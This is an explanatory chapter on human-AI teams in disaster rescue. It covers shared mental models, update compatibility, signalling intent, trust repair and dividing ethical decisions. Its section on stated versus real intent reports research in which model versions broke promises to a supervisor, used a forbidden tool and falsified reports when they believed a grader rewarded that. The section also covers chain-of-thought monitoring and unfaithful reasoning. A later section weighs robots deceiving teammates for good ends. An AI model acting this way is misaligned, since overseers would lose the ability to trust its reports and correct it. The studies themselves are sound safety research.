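Researchers can ask team members to rate statements about the task, sort cards into groups, arrange actions on a map, or rate how closely each pair of concepts is related. Software can turn the relatedness ratings into a network for each member, with lines linking the concepts that member considers closely related. The researchers then compare the networks.

A simple way to compare two people's mental models is to divide the number of links they share by the number of links that either of them has. If a medic and a commander each draw five links and three are the same, they have drawn seven different links in total and score 3/7, or about 0.43. To measure accuracy, researchers usually compare a team member's model with an expert's, which works only if the expert is right.

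*The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000) reports an experiment in which 56 pairs of students flew missions in a combat flight simulator. Pairs with more similar models of the task and of the team worked together better and performed better. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 23 studies covering 1,511 human teams. The table gives the average correlations, corrected for unreliable measurement.

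| How researchers represented members' knowledge | Correlation with teamwork | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Network of related concepts | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Concept map or card sorting | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| No representation of how concepts are connected | 0.05 | 0.32 |

The similarity of teammates' mental models predicted performance about equally well across the methods used to measure it. It predicted teamwork, such as coordination and planning, only when researchers measured how people organised their knowledge. Some of these results come from just three studies, so the differences between methods are uncertain.

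A correlation of 0.3 is useful but modest, accounting for about 9% of the variation in performance. It doesn't establish that similar models cause good performance, because teams that work well together may come to think alike. The meta-analysis also left out studies that measured only accuracy, so it can't show how much agreeing on something false harms a team. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus point out that card sorting and paired ratings are least practical in disaster response, medicine and the military, where shared models may matter most.

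### Knowledge or interaction

Nancy Cooke, who led the software pilot experiment, and her colleagues proposed a rival account in 2013. They argued that a team's thinking consists of its interaction, and that researchers should study it by observing the team at work rather than comparing what its members know. On this view, two people could have nearly identical knowledge and still fail as a team because neither passed on a warning.

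The two accounts lead to different tests for a rescue team. To look for matching knowledge, a researcher would question the responders before the operation. One who followed Cooke might instead cut the radio link between the robot and the commander during an exercise, and see whether the commander still learned from someone else that a wall was moving.

Cooke's approach suits teams with machines because it doesn't require anyone to decide what a machine knows. But it is less helpful before a team has worked together, when a commander needs to judge whether the members are ready. It may also be compatible with the shared mental models account. In the flight simulator experiment, teammates with similar mental models performed better because they worked together better, which suggests that shared knowledge matters because of how it changes interaction.

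Lindley and colleagues combine the two. In their account, team members build a shared understanding and act on it, but their understandings diverge as the work changes, and they have to rebuild a shared one. Suppose the team's shared files contain a plan for the robot to search the north wing, and the responders later decide that the wing is too dangerous. The robot still has access to the plan, but the plan no longer matches the responders' intentions. Lindley and colleagues developed this account from two studies of teams and their own work with AI agents, and have not yet tested it on new teams.

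Language models may be especially prone to such drift. Lindley and colleagues cite research in which the models did less than people to make sure that they and their partner understood each other, and seemed to assume that they did. Most research offers little evidence on how teams develop over long periods. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies and found that they concentrated on assigning roles and developing shared models, with much less on long-term improvement.

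### What it means for an AI to hold a model

An AI can hold a mental model in a practical sense, without human-like understanding, if it stores information about the task and its teammates and uses it to choose what to do. Humr and colleagues argue that autonomous systems can't share awareness with people, partly because they can't reason about what would have happened in other circumstances. This objection is weaker than it was, because today's language models can answer many questions of that kind. But it is still hard to tell whether their answers reflect the information that guides their actions.

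In a human–autonomy team, the people need a model of the AI, the AI needs a model of the people, and the team needs some way to check that these models are compatible. Designers have mostly worked on people's model of the AI, for example by adding explanations. Lindley and colleagues note that the AI often has no model of the person. Without one, a robot might give a paramedic and an untrained volunteer the same instructions for applying a tourniquet.

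There is limited evidence on whether it matters that the person and the AI each have a model of the other. *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making* (2023), a dissertation from Georgia Tech, reports that performance improved when both had such a model, but the effects were mixed when only one did. In Narayanan and Feigh's experiment, some participants received an accurate description of how the two agents could come into conflict and how this affected the agents' maps. Their decisions improved over time compared with those of participants who received no description, and they were no slower. They also judged the agents' relative competence more accurately when the agents conflicted.

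A team could check whether its members' mental models are compatible by asking each member to predict what another would do. A medic might predict that the robot will stop cutting if the survivor withdraws consent, and the team could test this in an exercise. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2021 demonstration in which software inferred from the actions of a simulated medical team whether its members had conflicting models. However, the software needed a full description of the task in advance, which a team would not have for a collapsed building. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a theoretical review, concluded that researchers still did not know how such models form in these teams or how to quantify them.

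### Learning where an AI fails

Knowing that a triage program is right in 80% of cases doesn't tell a medic which 20% to worry about. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong. To study how people learn this boundary, they used a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective.

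Players gained 4 cents for accepting a correct judgment from the AI, Marvin, and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have a computer find the right answer, which earned them nothing and lost them nothing. Always accepting the judgments of an AI that was right 80% of the time would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so players could profit only by learning when Marvin failed.

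One player worked with a version of Marvin that failed on small circles. She first learned to distrust small red circles, then small blue ones, and finally realised that colour didn't matter. Players generally did better when the errors followed a simple rule without exceptions and when the objects had fewer visible features. Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who weren't trying, which may also have removed some who tried but never found the pattern.

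A medic could learn such a rule if a program reliably failed on, say, patients with low body temperature. Current language models rarely fail so predictably. Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026), in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, argue that people misjudge these systems because they expect them to behave like older machines or human colleagues. A person who can write a careful analysis of a hard case can usually handle an easy one, but a language model that does well on the hard case may still fail on the easy one. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared how different patterns of error affect teams.

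### When an update breaks the model

A software update can invalidate what a medic has learned about an AI teammate. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor who has learned to trust an AI's predictions about elderly patients. A new version raises the AI's accuracy from 95% to 98% but makes its mistakes on these patients, so the doctor now trusts it in the wrong cases.

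They measure this risk with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version keeps:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

Suppose the old version is right in 80 of 100 cases and the new one in 90, including only 72 of the 80 that the old one got right. The score is 72/80, or 0.9. The update fixes 18 old errors but introduces eight new ones, all in cases where the medic had learned to rely on the AI.

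Suppose the medic knows exactly where the old version fails and is right in 80% of the cases they decide themselves. The table shows how the team then performs.

| | AI alone | Medic follows the AI in | Team's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80 | the 80 cases it gets right | 80 + 16 = 96 |
| After the update, with old habits | 90 | the same 80 cases | 72 + 16 = 88 |
| After relearning the AI's errors | 90 | the 90 cases it gets right | 90 + 8 = 98 |

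An update that makes the AI more accurate can still make the team worse if it introduces new kinds of error, until the medic learns what they are. Bansal and colleagues found the same effect in a game where players worked with an AI called Marvin. Halfway through 150 rounds, they raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Players did worse than they would have without the update if it introduced new kinds of error, but their results improved if it didn't.

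The researchers also trained programs to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The later versions were more accurate, but their compatibility scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. Developers can raise the score by adding a penalty for new errors during training. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) explains that a heavier penalty tends to reduce accuracy, though Bansal and colleagues found that some compatibility could be gained with little loss of accuracy.

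Nobody can calculate this score for an ethical decision without agreed answers. A rescue service could still run the old and new versions on the same practice cases and list every recommendation that changed. But the service shouldn't require the answers to stay the same, because that would also preserve the old version's moral mistakes. Someone has to review the changes and tell the medics about the ones the service accepts.

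### How an AI changes what people share

An AI can also change the mental models that people share. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024, revised 2026) reports two randomised experiments on this.

In one study, 97 people used ChatGPT to answer customer complaints. The researchers had instructed it to be either warm or formal. Each participant then discussed the work face to face with an interviewer who didn't know which version they had used. Participants' remarks contained an average of 3.00 words that their own chatbot had used, compared with 2.79 that matched a chatbot of the other kind. The effect is small, but the task doesn't easily explain it, since everyone had the same one. It is evidence about vocabulary more than thought, because participants' written strategies for handling complaints did not differ significantly between the groups.

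In the other experiment, 20 teams of three or four people spent 40 minutes on a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. An AI "Puzzle Master" interrupted at fixed times with recorded clues, which were either helpful or unhelpful and in either a human-sounding or a robotic voice. Teams talked more about whatever the AI had just mentioned. They adopted its terms most readily when it was helpful and sounded human. When it was unhelpful, they resisted its terms for the main parts of the puzzle but picked up its words for minor details. Yet 77% of participants did not consider it a member of the team.

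Afterwards, participants rated how far their team agreed on strategy. With helpful clues, agreement was similar whether the voice sounded human or robotic, but with unhelpful clues, it was lower when the voice sounded human. Riedl and colleagues suggest that people could unite against an obviously artificial voice but had more trouble excluding a human-sounding one.

That explanation is interesting but poorly supported. Each group had only five teams, and the reported test statistic for the difference doesn't match its p-value. Every team worked with an AI, so the experiment can compare kinds of AI but not show whether having one helped or harmed shared understanding. The ratings also measured whether people felt they agreed, not whether they were right.

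The effect on attention and vocabulary could still matter in a rescue. If the robot keeps describing a survivor's refusal of an amputation as a "delay", responders may start to discuss it as a scheduling problem. They might notice and reject a bad recommendation but not notice how the robot's wording influences them.

### Shared values or known differences

Knowing a teammate includes knowing what they value. It is less obvious that teammates need to have the same values.

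Shared values make delegation easier. A commander who loses contact with the robot can be more confident about its choices if it weighs risks as the commander would. In McVay and colleagues' study, military medics mostly chose to delegate to an AI with priorities like their own. But shared values can be unjustified, just as shared beliefs can be inaccurate. If a medic and an AI both favour comrades, for example, neither will object on behalf of a wounded stranger.

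A teammate with different values is more likely to object, and knowing how its values differ helps people interpret the objection. In the earlier triage example, the medic evacuates casualties whose chance of an emergency is above 17%, while the AI recommends evacuation above 9% because it gives missed emergencies more weight. If the medic estimates the chance at 12% and the AI recommends evacuation, they may agree completely about the facts. If the medic estimates it at 3%, the AI's estimate must be at least three times as high, so the medic should ask what it has detected. A medic who didn't know the AI's priorities couldn't tell these two cases apart.

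This works only if the difference is stable. A medic can't account for an AI's priorities if they shift with the wording of a question or after an unannounced update. The team also has to preserve the difference. Riedl and colleagues warn that AI could narrow the range of views in a group by drawing people towards the same language and expectations.

Some differences between teammates are unacceptable even when everyone knows about them. A responder gains little from knowing that a robot gives no weight to consent if the robot is already cutting. Teammates therefore need common rules for acts that could seriously wrong someone, though they can have different reasons for following them. Two surgeons may disagree about whether a patient's life matters more than the patient's wishes, yet both follow the hospital's rule on consent.

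The need for shared values also depends on who decides. When the AI advises, a known difference in values can be an advantage, because the medic hears another view and can reject it. Shared priorities matter more when the AI decides while out of contact, because nobody can correct for the difference at the time.

None of these experiments compared teams that shared values with teams that knew where their values differed. A rescue service could start making this comparison by giving each medic and AI pair 100 practice cases and asking the medic to predict the AI's choices. Suppose one pair disagrees on five cases and the medic predicts none of these disagreements, while another pair disagrees on 20 and the medic predicts 18. The first pair agrees more often, but its medic is surprised five times and the second medic only twice. The AI should also try to predict the medic's choices, so that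 it can raise the medic's likely objections before it acts.

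## Recognising and showing intent

A responder may know that a rescue robot normally searches the lower floors first, but not why it has just turned back. Knowledge of a teammate's habits is part of a shared mental model. Intent is more temporary, because it is the goal a teammate is pursuing now and the action it will take next. Lyons and colleagues cite research finding that, among teams working under time pressure, the best were good at conveying their high-level intent.

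Benevolence is separate from intent and concerns whose interests the goal serves. If the robot announces that it will amputate the trapped survivor's leg so that it can continue the search, the responders know exactly what it intends, but the survivor has good reason to doubt its benevolence.

Lee and See argued in 2004 that automation has no intentions, so people who call it benevolent are judging its designer. Lyons and colleagues expect people to attribute intentions to the machine itself as it becomes more autonomous. Even if people do, a rescue service needs to ask who chose the machine's goals and for whose benefit.

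### Inferring a goal from a choice

A robot that recognises a medic's goal can help without waiting for instructions. One way to recognise the goal is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which gives outcomes a numerical value, and the machine learns which actions earn the most reward. The inverse method estimates the reward function that would explain a person's actions. It usually assumes that the person chooses actions for the reward they bring, and that each action affects which situation is likely to come next.

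Suppose a medic can go to one critically injured person or to three people with less serious injuries, and goes to the critically injured person. The robot considers two possible goals, "save the most" and "treat the worst-off first", and works out how valuable each option would be under each goal.

| | Value under "save the most" | Value under "worst-off first" |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the critically injured person (the medic's choice) | 1 | 3 |
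| Go to the three others | 3 | 1 |

The inference then has three steps:

1. The robot starts at even odds, so each goal has a probability of 0.5.
2. It calculates how likely the medic's choice would be under each goal. People don't always pick the best option, so it assumes that the probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of its value. Under "worst-off first", the probability is e<sup>3</sup>/(e<sup>3</sup> + e<sup>1</sup>), or about 0.88. Under "save the most", it is e<sup>1</sup>/(e<sup>1</sup> + e<sup>3</sup>), or about 0.12.
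3. It updates the odds with Bayes' rule. The probability of "worst-off first" becomes (0.5 × 0.88)/(0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12), which is 0.88.

A second choice of the same kind would raise the probability to 0.98, while the opposite choice would bring it back to 0.5.

### What a choice does not reveal

The calculation is only as reliable as its assumption about why the medic acted. If a commander ordered the medic into that room, the medic would have gone there whichever goal they had, so the probability should stay at 0.5.

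Haste also weakens the evidence, because a medic with two seconds to decide will pick the worse option more often. A robot that ignores this will be too confident. If the robot instead allows for haste by multiplying all the values by a quarter, the probability of "worst-off first" rises only to 0.62.

A person's mistakes can lead the robot to infer the wrong goal. The medic may have gone to the critically injured person's room to save the most people, thinking that the three people were there too.

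Duties are harder to handle. The medic may have promised to come back to the critically injured person, but the robot considered only two goals, so it attributes the choice to one of them. If it had included the promise as a third explanation, as likely at the start as each of the other two and fitting the choice as well as "worst-off first" does, the probability of "worst-off first" would be 0.47.

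A longer list of explanations would not solve the whole problem, because a reward function gives everything a value that can be outweighed. Suppose the robot sees the medic respect a patient's refusal and infers that respecting a refusal is worth 3. It would then override the next refusal for a benefit worth 4, although the medic may regard refusals as final. The weighted total in *Ethics in Human-AI Teaming* has the same weakness.

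Lyons and colleagues point out other assumptions that fail in a changing mission. Most methods analyse a complete record of behaviour afterwards, assume that the person's preferences stay the same, and use the result to imitate the person. But a robot that imitated the medic would go to the same casualty, even though it might be more useful helping the other three. In 2020, Hughes and colleagues demonstrated an algorithm that tracks changing preferences in real time, which solves some of these problems.

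Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, add that most real situations involve several people whose values conflict, and that inference alone can't resolve these conflicts. For an important decision, it is safer to treat the inference as a guess and ask. The medic could correct the robot in a few words, such as "I was ordered here."

### Making a machine's intent visible

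People also need to recognise the machine's intent. Lyons and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which a robot's failure to signal its intent delayed the handover of objects between robots and people.

The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues developed for the US Army, divides what a machine should show into three levels. For the rescue robot, they might look like this:

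- Level 1 covers its current state, goal and plan. The robot is heading for the north stairwell to reach someone it heard there.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning. It chose that route because rubble blocks the south corridor.
- Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, and how sure it is. It expects to arrive in four minutes, with a one-in-five chance that it will have to turn back.

Lyons and colleagues compare intent to the highest level because both concern future behaviour, though a teammate also needs the goal from level 1. An ethical decision also calls for a statement of who will be worse off under the plan, which the levels do not specifically require. The responders should know that someone in the south wing will wait longer.

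A machine can also show its intent through the way it moves. Lyons and colleagues describe a taxonomy with three properties:

- Explicable behaviour fits the goal that people believe the machine has.
- Predictable behaviour fits the action that people expect.
- Legible behaviour lets people tell which of several possible goals the machine is pursuing.

Suppose a robot enters a corridor with two survivors at the far end, one on each side. If it drives down the middle, its behaviour is explicable, because it is approaching both survivors, and predictable to anyone who expects the shortest route. But its behaviour isn't legible, because a responder can't tell which survivor it will reach first. If the robot moves towards the left wall early, it may take a second or two longer, but the responder can send someone to the survivor on the right.

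Machines that learn by trial and error often behave in ways people find strange. One program playing *Pac-Man* ignored nearby food and moved towards a hostile ghost, which people could neither explain nor predict. In another game, spacecraft learned to spin as they flew. Nobody could explain the spinning by the game's goal, but a human could still work with them. A rescue team should therefore worry less about odd movements than about movements that hide a choice between people.

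Legible movement shows where a robot is going but not why. The robot might turn towards one survivor because that person is more badly hurt or because that person is a soldier, and its path would be the same in both cases.

### Robots described as benevolent

Researchers have tested whether people respond to a machine's stated benevolence. *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (Lyons et al., 2021) reports an experiment in which 320 participants watched a video of a robot guarding an entrance. The robot let in visitors whose credentials it could verify and sent the others back to a checkpoint. It used a non-lethal device on one of the three visitors, who was working with the researchers.

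The experiment varied the robot's reliability and which of four accounts of its social intent participants read, with about 40 people per combination. Reliability and stated intent both affected how trustworthy participants judged the robot to be, and reliability also affected their trust in it. Participants who read that the robot would sacrifice itself for people rated its benevolence and integrity higher than those who read other accounts.

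A follow-up with 340 participants, *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent* (2022), compared benevolent with self-protective intent and varied how much authority the robot had to make decisions. People trusted the benevolent robot more. The stated intent seemed to matter most when the robot could decide whether to act on it. In both experiments, people were more favourable to using the robot in military settings than in public ones.

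*Responsible (use of) AI* describes a hypothetical rescue robot that finds a victim and expresses an interest in helping, then drives past because it has no authority to leave its programmed route. The victim would probably have been less upset if the robot had stayed silent. A robot should therefore offer only the help it has the authority and capability to give.

The experiments measured how people react to a claim of benevolence they could not check. A manufacturer could perhaps win the same trust by changing only how it describes the robot. *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* suggests that telling the public about a robot's intent-based programming may increase acceptance of robots that use force. This information would justify acceptance only if it were true and the robot acted on the stated intent.

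### Trust after an unethical act

A team may learn more about an AI's intent from its conduct than from its description. *Towards Ethical AI* (Schelble, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) studied forty teams of two people and one autonomous teammate over three simulated missions. In each mission, the autonomous teammate acted ethically or unethically, then apologised or denied it.

People in teams with an unethical teammate trusted it and the team as a whole significantly less, and neither apologies nor denials effectively restored their trust. Yet the teams' scores did not suffer and the unethical teammates had shorter times, so a commander who looked only at scores and speed would have seen no reason to remove them.

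An earlier experiment by Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues (2023), *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, seems to contradict this. It also used three missions, with a person secretly playing the AI. Unethical acts affected nearly every measure of trust, but trust in the AI had returned to its Mission 1 level by Mission 3. However, the researchers measured trust after each mission, so the Mission 1 level already reflected the first unethical act. People may have become used to the AI's behaviour without trusting it as much as they would have trusted an ethical teammate.

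In *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming*, Textor, Schelble and other researchers report that focus group participants thought less of an AI after it acted unethically, and that its apologies and denials did not repair the damage. But participants felt they could still trust it to perform tasks. They apparently doubted its intent more than its ability, and a single trust score would not distinguish between the two.

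Apologies can help after an ordinary mistake. *The effect of social-cognitive recovery strategies on likability, capability and trust* found that observers liked a robot that simply apologised and were more willing to use it. One plausible reason for the difference is that an apology for a mistake leaves the robot's goal looking sound, whereas when the goal itself seems wrong, people have stopped believing the robot and so don't believe its apology either.

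*The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* reports interviews with fourteen US Air Force pilots, who described what might repair their trust in an AI teammate. They saw themselves almost as parents of a developing machine. They would feel responsible for its early misconduct and might not trust it less, but they would be less forgiving once it had matured. At that stage, they would want to understand how it had reached its decision and see signs of improvement, though they doubted they could understand its processing.

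The pilots' answers suggest that repair must include a change people can check. If the rescue robot amputates without consent, the service could correct the rule that allowed it, then show responders how the robot now behaves in similar cases. None of these studies tested such a repair.

### Whether stated intent is real intent

An AI can state one goal and act on another, even if its designers don't mean to deceive anyone. Developers train language models partly by having an automated grader score the models' answers. A model may learn to pursue whatever the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that shares their goal.

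Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run with no safety training, and trained copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

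Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of the model | Documents say the grader rewards task completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The supervisor asked for the same promise in every case, so the promise barely helped predict what the late version would do. The late version's belief about the grader predicted its behaviour much better. In a second test, which involved falsifying reports, this belief also affected the late version's behaviour far more than the early version's.

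These were unfinished models without safety training, and the tests involved computer tasks, so the percentages don't apply to a finished rescue system. But the results show why good behaviour in exercises is limited evidence of intent. If a rescue service scores its robot on asking for consent, the robot may ask because of the score and stop asking when nobody is scoring it.

Reading a model's reasoning can help people recognise its intent. Many language models write out a chain of thought, the steps leading to their answer, and the late version of o3 often stated in its chain of thought that it would break its promise. Guan, Wang and colleagues report in *Monitoring Monitorability* that monitoring these chains has been effective at detecting misbehaviour, though changes in training could make it less so. Højmark and colleagues also describe a case where the reasoning revealed nothing. In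 about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that written reasoning is not enough to explain a model's decision. In one kind of test, researchers slip a suggested answer into a question. If the model changes its answer to match, they check whether its reasoning mentions the suggestion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. A model can also misdescribe how it does simple arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a memorised table, but when asked how, it described carrying digits, as taught in school.

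Researchers disagree about how much such omissions matter. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites the counterargument that a model may leave out an influence because it has limited room to reason, which makes its account incomplete but not false. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) notes that models trained to reason are more faithful than others, though far from perfect. The tests above also used older models.

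Whether a model's written reasoning is faithful also depends on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that it tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. Otherwise, the model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. This is worrying for ethical advice, because a model can often give a moral verdict without working anything out. The reasons it gives may then have played no part in the verdict, even if they are good reasons.

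Good reasons still have value for a survivor who is owed a justification, whoever or whatever produced them, but the responder can't tell from them what the AI will do next time. A rescue service could learn this by changing one fact in a practice case, as in the test for tracking people's reasons. If an AI recommends treating a soldier before a civilian and cites only their injuries, the service could swap their occupations and keep the injuries the same. A different recommendation would show that the injuries were not the AI's only reason.

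### Deceiving a teammate for the team's good

Chakraborti and Kambhampati point out that an AI can mislead its teammates without malice or misunderstanding, even when it shares their goal. If it can predict how people will react to a message, it can choose a false one because it will lead them to do something useful.

They asked 147 people to imagine a search-and-rescue operation after an earthquake, with little capacity for communication, and judge three kinds of behaviour:

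- A rescuer falsely reports that an area is clear, so that a teammate will search elsewhere.
- A rescuer who is taking a roundabout route falsely blames one blocked door, because the true explanation involves several piles of rubble.
- A rescuer without a key blocks a teammate's path, so that the teammate has to unlock a door that the rescuer also needs.

Each participant judged a human deceiving a human, a robot deceiving a human, or a human deceiving a robot. Opinion split into two camps, with few people in between. Participants viewed the deception of a human almost the same way whether a human or a robot did it, but they viewed the deception of a robot more favourably. They also tended to approve less if a human teammate would find out afterwards.

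Participants were much more willing to accept an explanation that was true but had played no part in the rescuer's planning, and only 15% objected to it when the two teammates were human. Many people would therefore accept the kind of after-the-fact reasoning that makes a language model's intent hard to check.

The argument for lying is strongest when it would save lives and there is no time to explain. But the false report in the first scenario is hardly shorter than an honest request, such as "Search the right side, I'll take the left." The false report is also more dangerous, because if the rescuer who sent it is injured, nobody will search the area the team believes is clear.

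Lies also make true messages less useful. Suppose a robot sends 100 reports that rooms are clear, and two are lies that save ten minutes each. If the responders find out and spend one minute rechecking every room, the team loses 100 minutes, while the lies saved only 20. Explaining the lie may not restore trust, since Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues (2024) found that an AI's explanations increased trust when it had disobeyed orders but reduced trust when it had lied.

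Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare the question with medicine, where doctors once routinely hid bad news from patients for their own good. Support for this has fallen greatly. A patient who doesn't know about a risk can't properly consent to it, and in *Chester v Afshar* (2004) a British court held a surgeon liable for not mentioning a 1–2% risk of paralysis. The patient did not have to prove that she would have refused the operation.

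Responders could agree beforehand to some deception, such as false alarms in a training exercise, but the trapped survivor has made no such agreement. If the robot exaggerates the danger to persuade her to accept an amputation, it may save her life, but her acceptance would not count as consent.

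## Interdependence and the division of an ethical decision

A team designing for interdependence, the last of the five requirements, has to settle who does which part of an ethical decision. The obvious approach is to give each part to whoever does it best, so a rescue robot would search and calculate while people make the judgments.

This approach goes back to 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues compared people and machines in a report on air traffic control. They thought people were better at noticing faint signals, improvising and exercising judgment, and machines better at reacting quickly, repeating routine work and calculating. Engineers have used versions of this list to divide work between people and machines ever since.

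### Why a list of strengths is not enough

Handing one part of a job to a machine changes the other parts, though Fitts's list treats them as separate. A medic who takes a casualty's pulse by hand also talks to her, and may learn that she would never accept an amputation. If a robot takes the pulse, the medic gets the number sooner but may miss the conversation. Someone also has to check the robot's sensor, which is a new task. Researchers use the term "substitution myth" for the belief that a machine can replace a person in one task and leave everything else unchanged.

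In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) describe running into this problem in a DARPA robotics competition. Operators controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a slow connection, and one task was to pick up a hose. The researchers recorded a successful sequence of movements and had the robot replay it. But the robot couldn't detect whether it had a good grip, and the operator had no chance to check during the replay.

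After many failures, the researchers let the operator see each movement before it happened, but an operator who saw a mistake coming could only abort the sequence. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a movement. During the competition, the team ran 50 sequences in the hose task and recovered from all eight failures. It finished first of 26 teams, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. The teams differed in many ways, so the result doesn't prove that this approach won the competition.

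Some systems reassign tasks as conditions change. Johnson and colleagues object that someone still has to predict how each change will affect the rest of the team. In an earlier article, *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), they similarly objected that levels of autonomy take too little account of how team members depend on one another.

### Required and opportunistic interdependence

In required interdependence, one member lacks something the task needs, such as a skill, information or enough time. For example, a responder who can't fit through a gap needs a robot to reach a survivor.

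In opportunistic interdependence, a team member could do a task alone but does better with help. For example, the robot can search a corridor by itself, but a responder with the building plans can tell it which doors lead to bedrooms. Warnings and progress reports are also optional help. Johnson and colleagues have the impression that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle such help.

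One dependency can create another. A blind person who relies on a guide dog to avoid obstacles also needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, a medic who relies on the robot to talk to a trapped survivor needs to know when the sound has cut out.

Coactive design is Johnson and colleagues' method for building systems around these relationships. It makes three demands, which apply to people as well as machines:

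- Observability: members can see what they need to know about one another's condition, knowledge and progress.
- Predictability: members act consistently enough for others to plan around them.
- Directability: members can change what others do, through orders, suggestions or warnings.

Johnson and colleagues illustrate these with a robot that the engineer Terrence Fong developed in 2001. When the robot was unsure whether it could drive over an obstacle, it sent its operator a picture and a yes-or-no question. The operator could see the obstacle, count on the robot to ask, and change its route by answering. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself. That default is sensible for driving over a rock, but a robot should not treat a survivor's silence as consent to an amputation.

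### An interdependence table for the rescue

Designers who use the method build an interdependence analysis table:

1. They break the task into steps and list the knowledge, skills and abilities that each step requires.
2. They list the possible arrangements of the team, in which one member performs a step and the others support it.
3. They give the performer a colour: green for someone who can do the step alone, yellow for someone who is not fully reliable, orange for someone who can do only part of it, and red for someone who can't do it at all.
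4. They also give each supporter a colour: green if their help could save effort, yellow if it could make the result more reliable, orange if the performer can't do without it, and red if they can't help.
5. They choose which relationships to support, and work out what each member must be able to observe, predict and direct.

The aim is to share enough information rather than as much as possible. Designers also have to repeat the analysis whenever they add a feature, because it may remove a check, as the replayed movements did.

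The table below is a simplified version for the rescue case, with words instead of colours. It assumes that only the robot is small enough to reach the survivors.

| Step | Who can perform it | Who can support | What must be observable | What must be directable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding casualties | Robot, not fully reliably | Responders with building plans (opportunistic) | Where the robot has searched, and with which sensors | Where it searches next |
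| Estimating survival | Robot or medic, neither fully reliably | Each can check the other (opportunistic) | What the estimate measures, and the signs behind it | The estimate, if a sign is wrong or out of date |
| Obtaining consent | Medic, but only the survivor can give it | Robot carries their voices (required) | What the medic told the survivor, and her own words | The plan, if she refuses or changes her mind |
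| Setting priorities | Commander, within the survivors' rights | Robot lists the options (opportunistic) | Who will wait under each option, and why | The order of rescue and the rule behind it |
| Acting | Robot, but only in part for an amputation | Medic guides it (required) | The next movement, before it starts | The movement, including a safe way to stop |
| Reviewing | Responders and an outside reviewer | Robot supplies its records (required) | Data, advice, objections and overrides | The rules for the next rescue |

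The steps also affect one another. If the robot both finds the survivors and estimates their chances, the medic knows the survivors only through estimates that the medic cannot check. The robot should therefore also send pictures and sound. Predictability matters most before an irreversible act. If the robot always announces a cut and waits before cutting, the medic can look away to help someone else without fear of missing it.

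### Where the ethical weight lies

Obtaining consent and setting priorities are clearly ethical steps. Acting is also one, because an amputation is irreversible, and so is the review, because the team must answer there for what it did. Finding casualties and estimating survival look like technical work, which would go to the machine under Fitts's list.

But an estimate can settle the moral question before anyone discusses it. Suppose the robot can bring out only one of the two survivors at a time, and predicts these chances:

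| | Chance of survival if rescued first | Chance of survival if rescued second |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious person with a trapped leg | 90% | 80% |
| Unconscious person with a head wound | 40% | 10% |

The conscious person goes first if the robot ranks people by their chance of survival, but the unconscious person goes first if it ranks them by how much going first improves that chance (30 percentage points, compared with 10). Ranking by improvement saves more people on average (0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, compared with 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0). Both rankings use the same predictions, so a commander who sees only a ranked list could think that the medical facts alone determined the order.

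The period over which a robot estimates survival also affects its ranking. If it estimates survival over the next five years, instead of until the survivor reaches hospital, it will rank many old and chronically ill people lower. The search can also set priorities that nobody chose. If the robot starts where its sensors work best, people under thick concrete will wait longest.

A team that wants a person to set priorities therefore has to involve that person earlier, when the team chooses what the robot will measure and where it will look.

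### Three designs for a triage team

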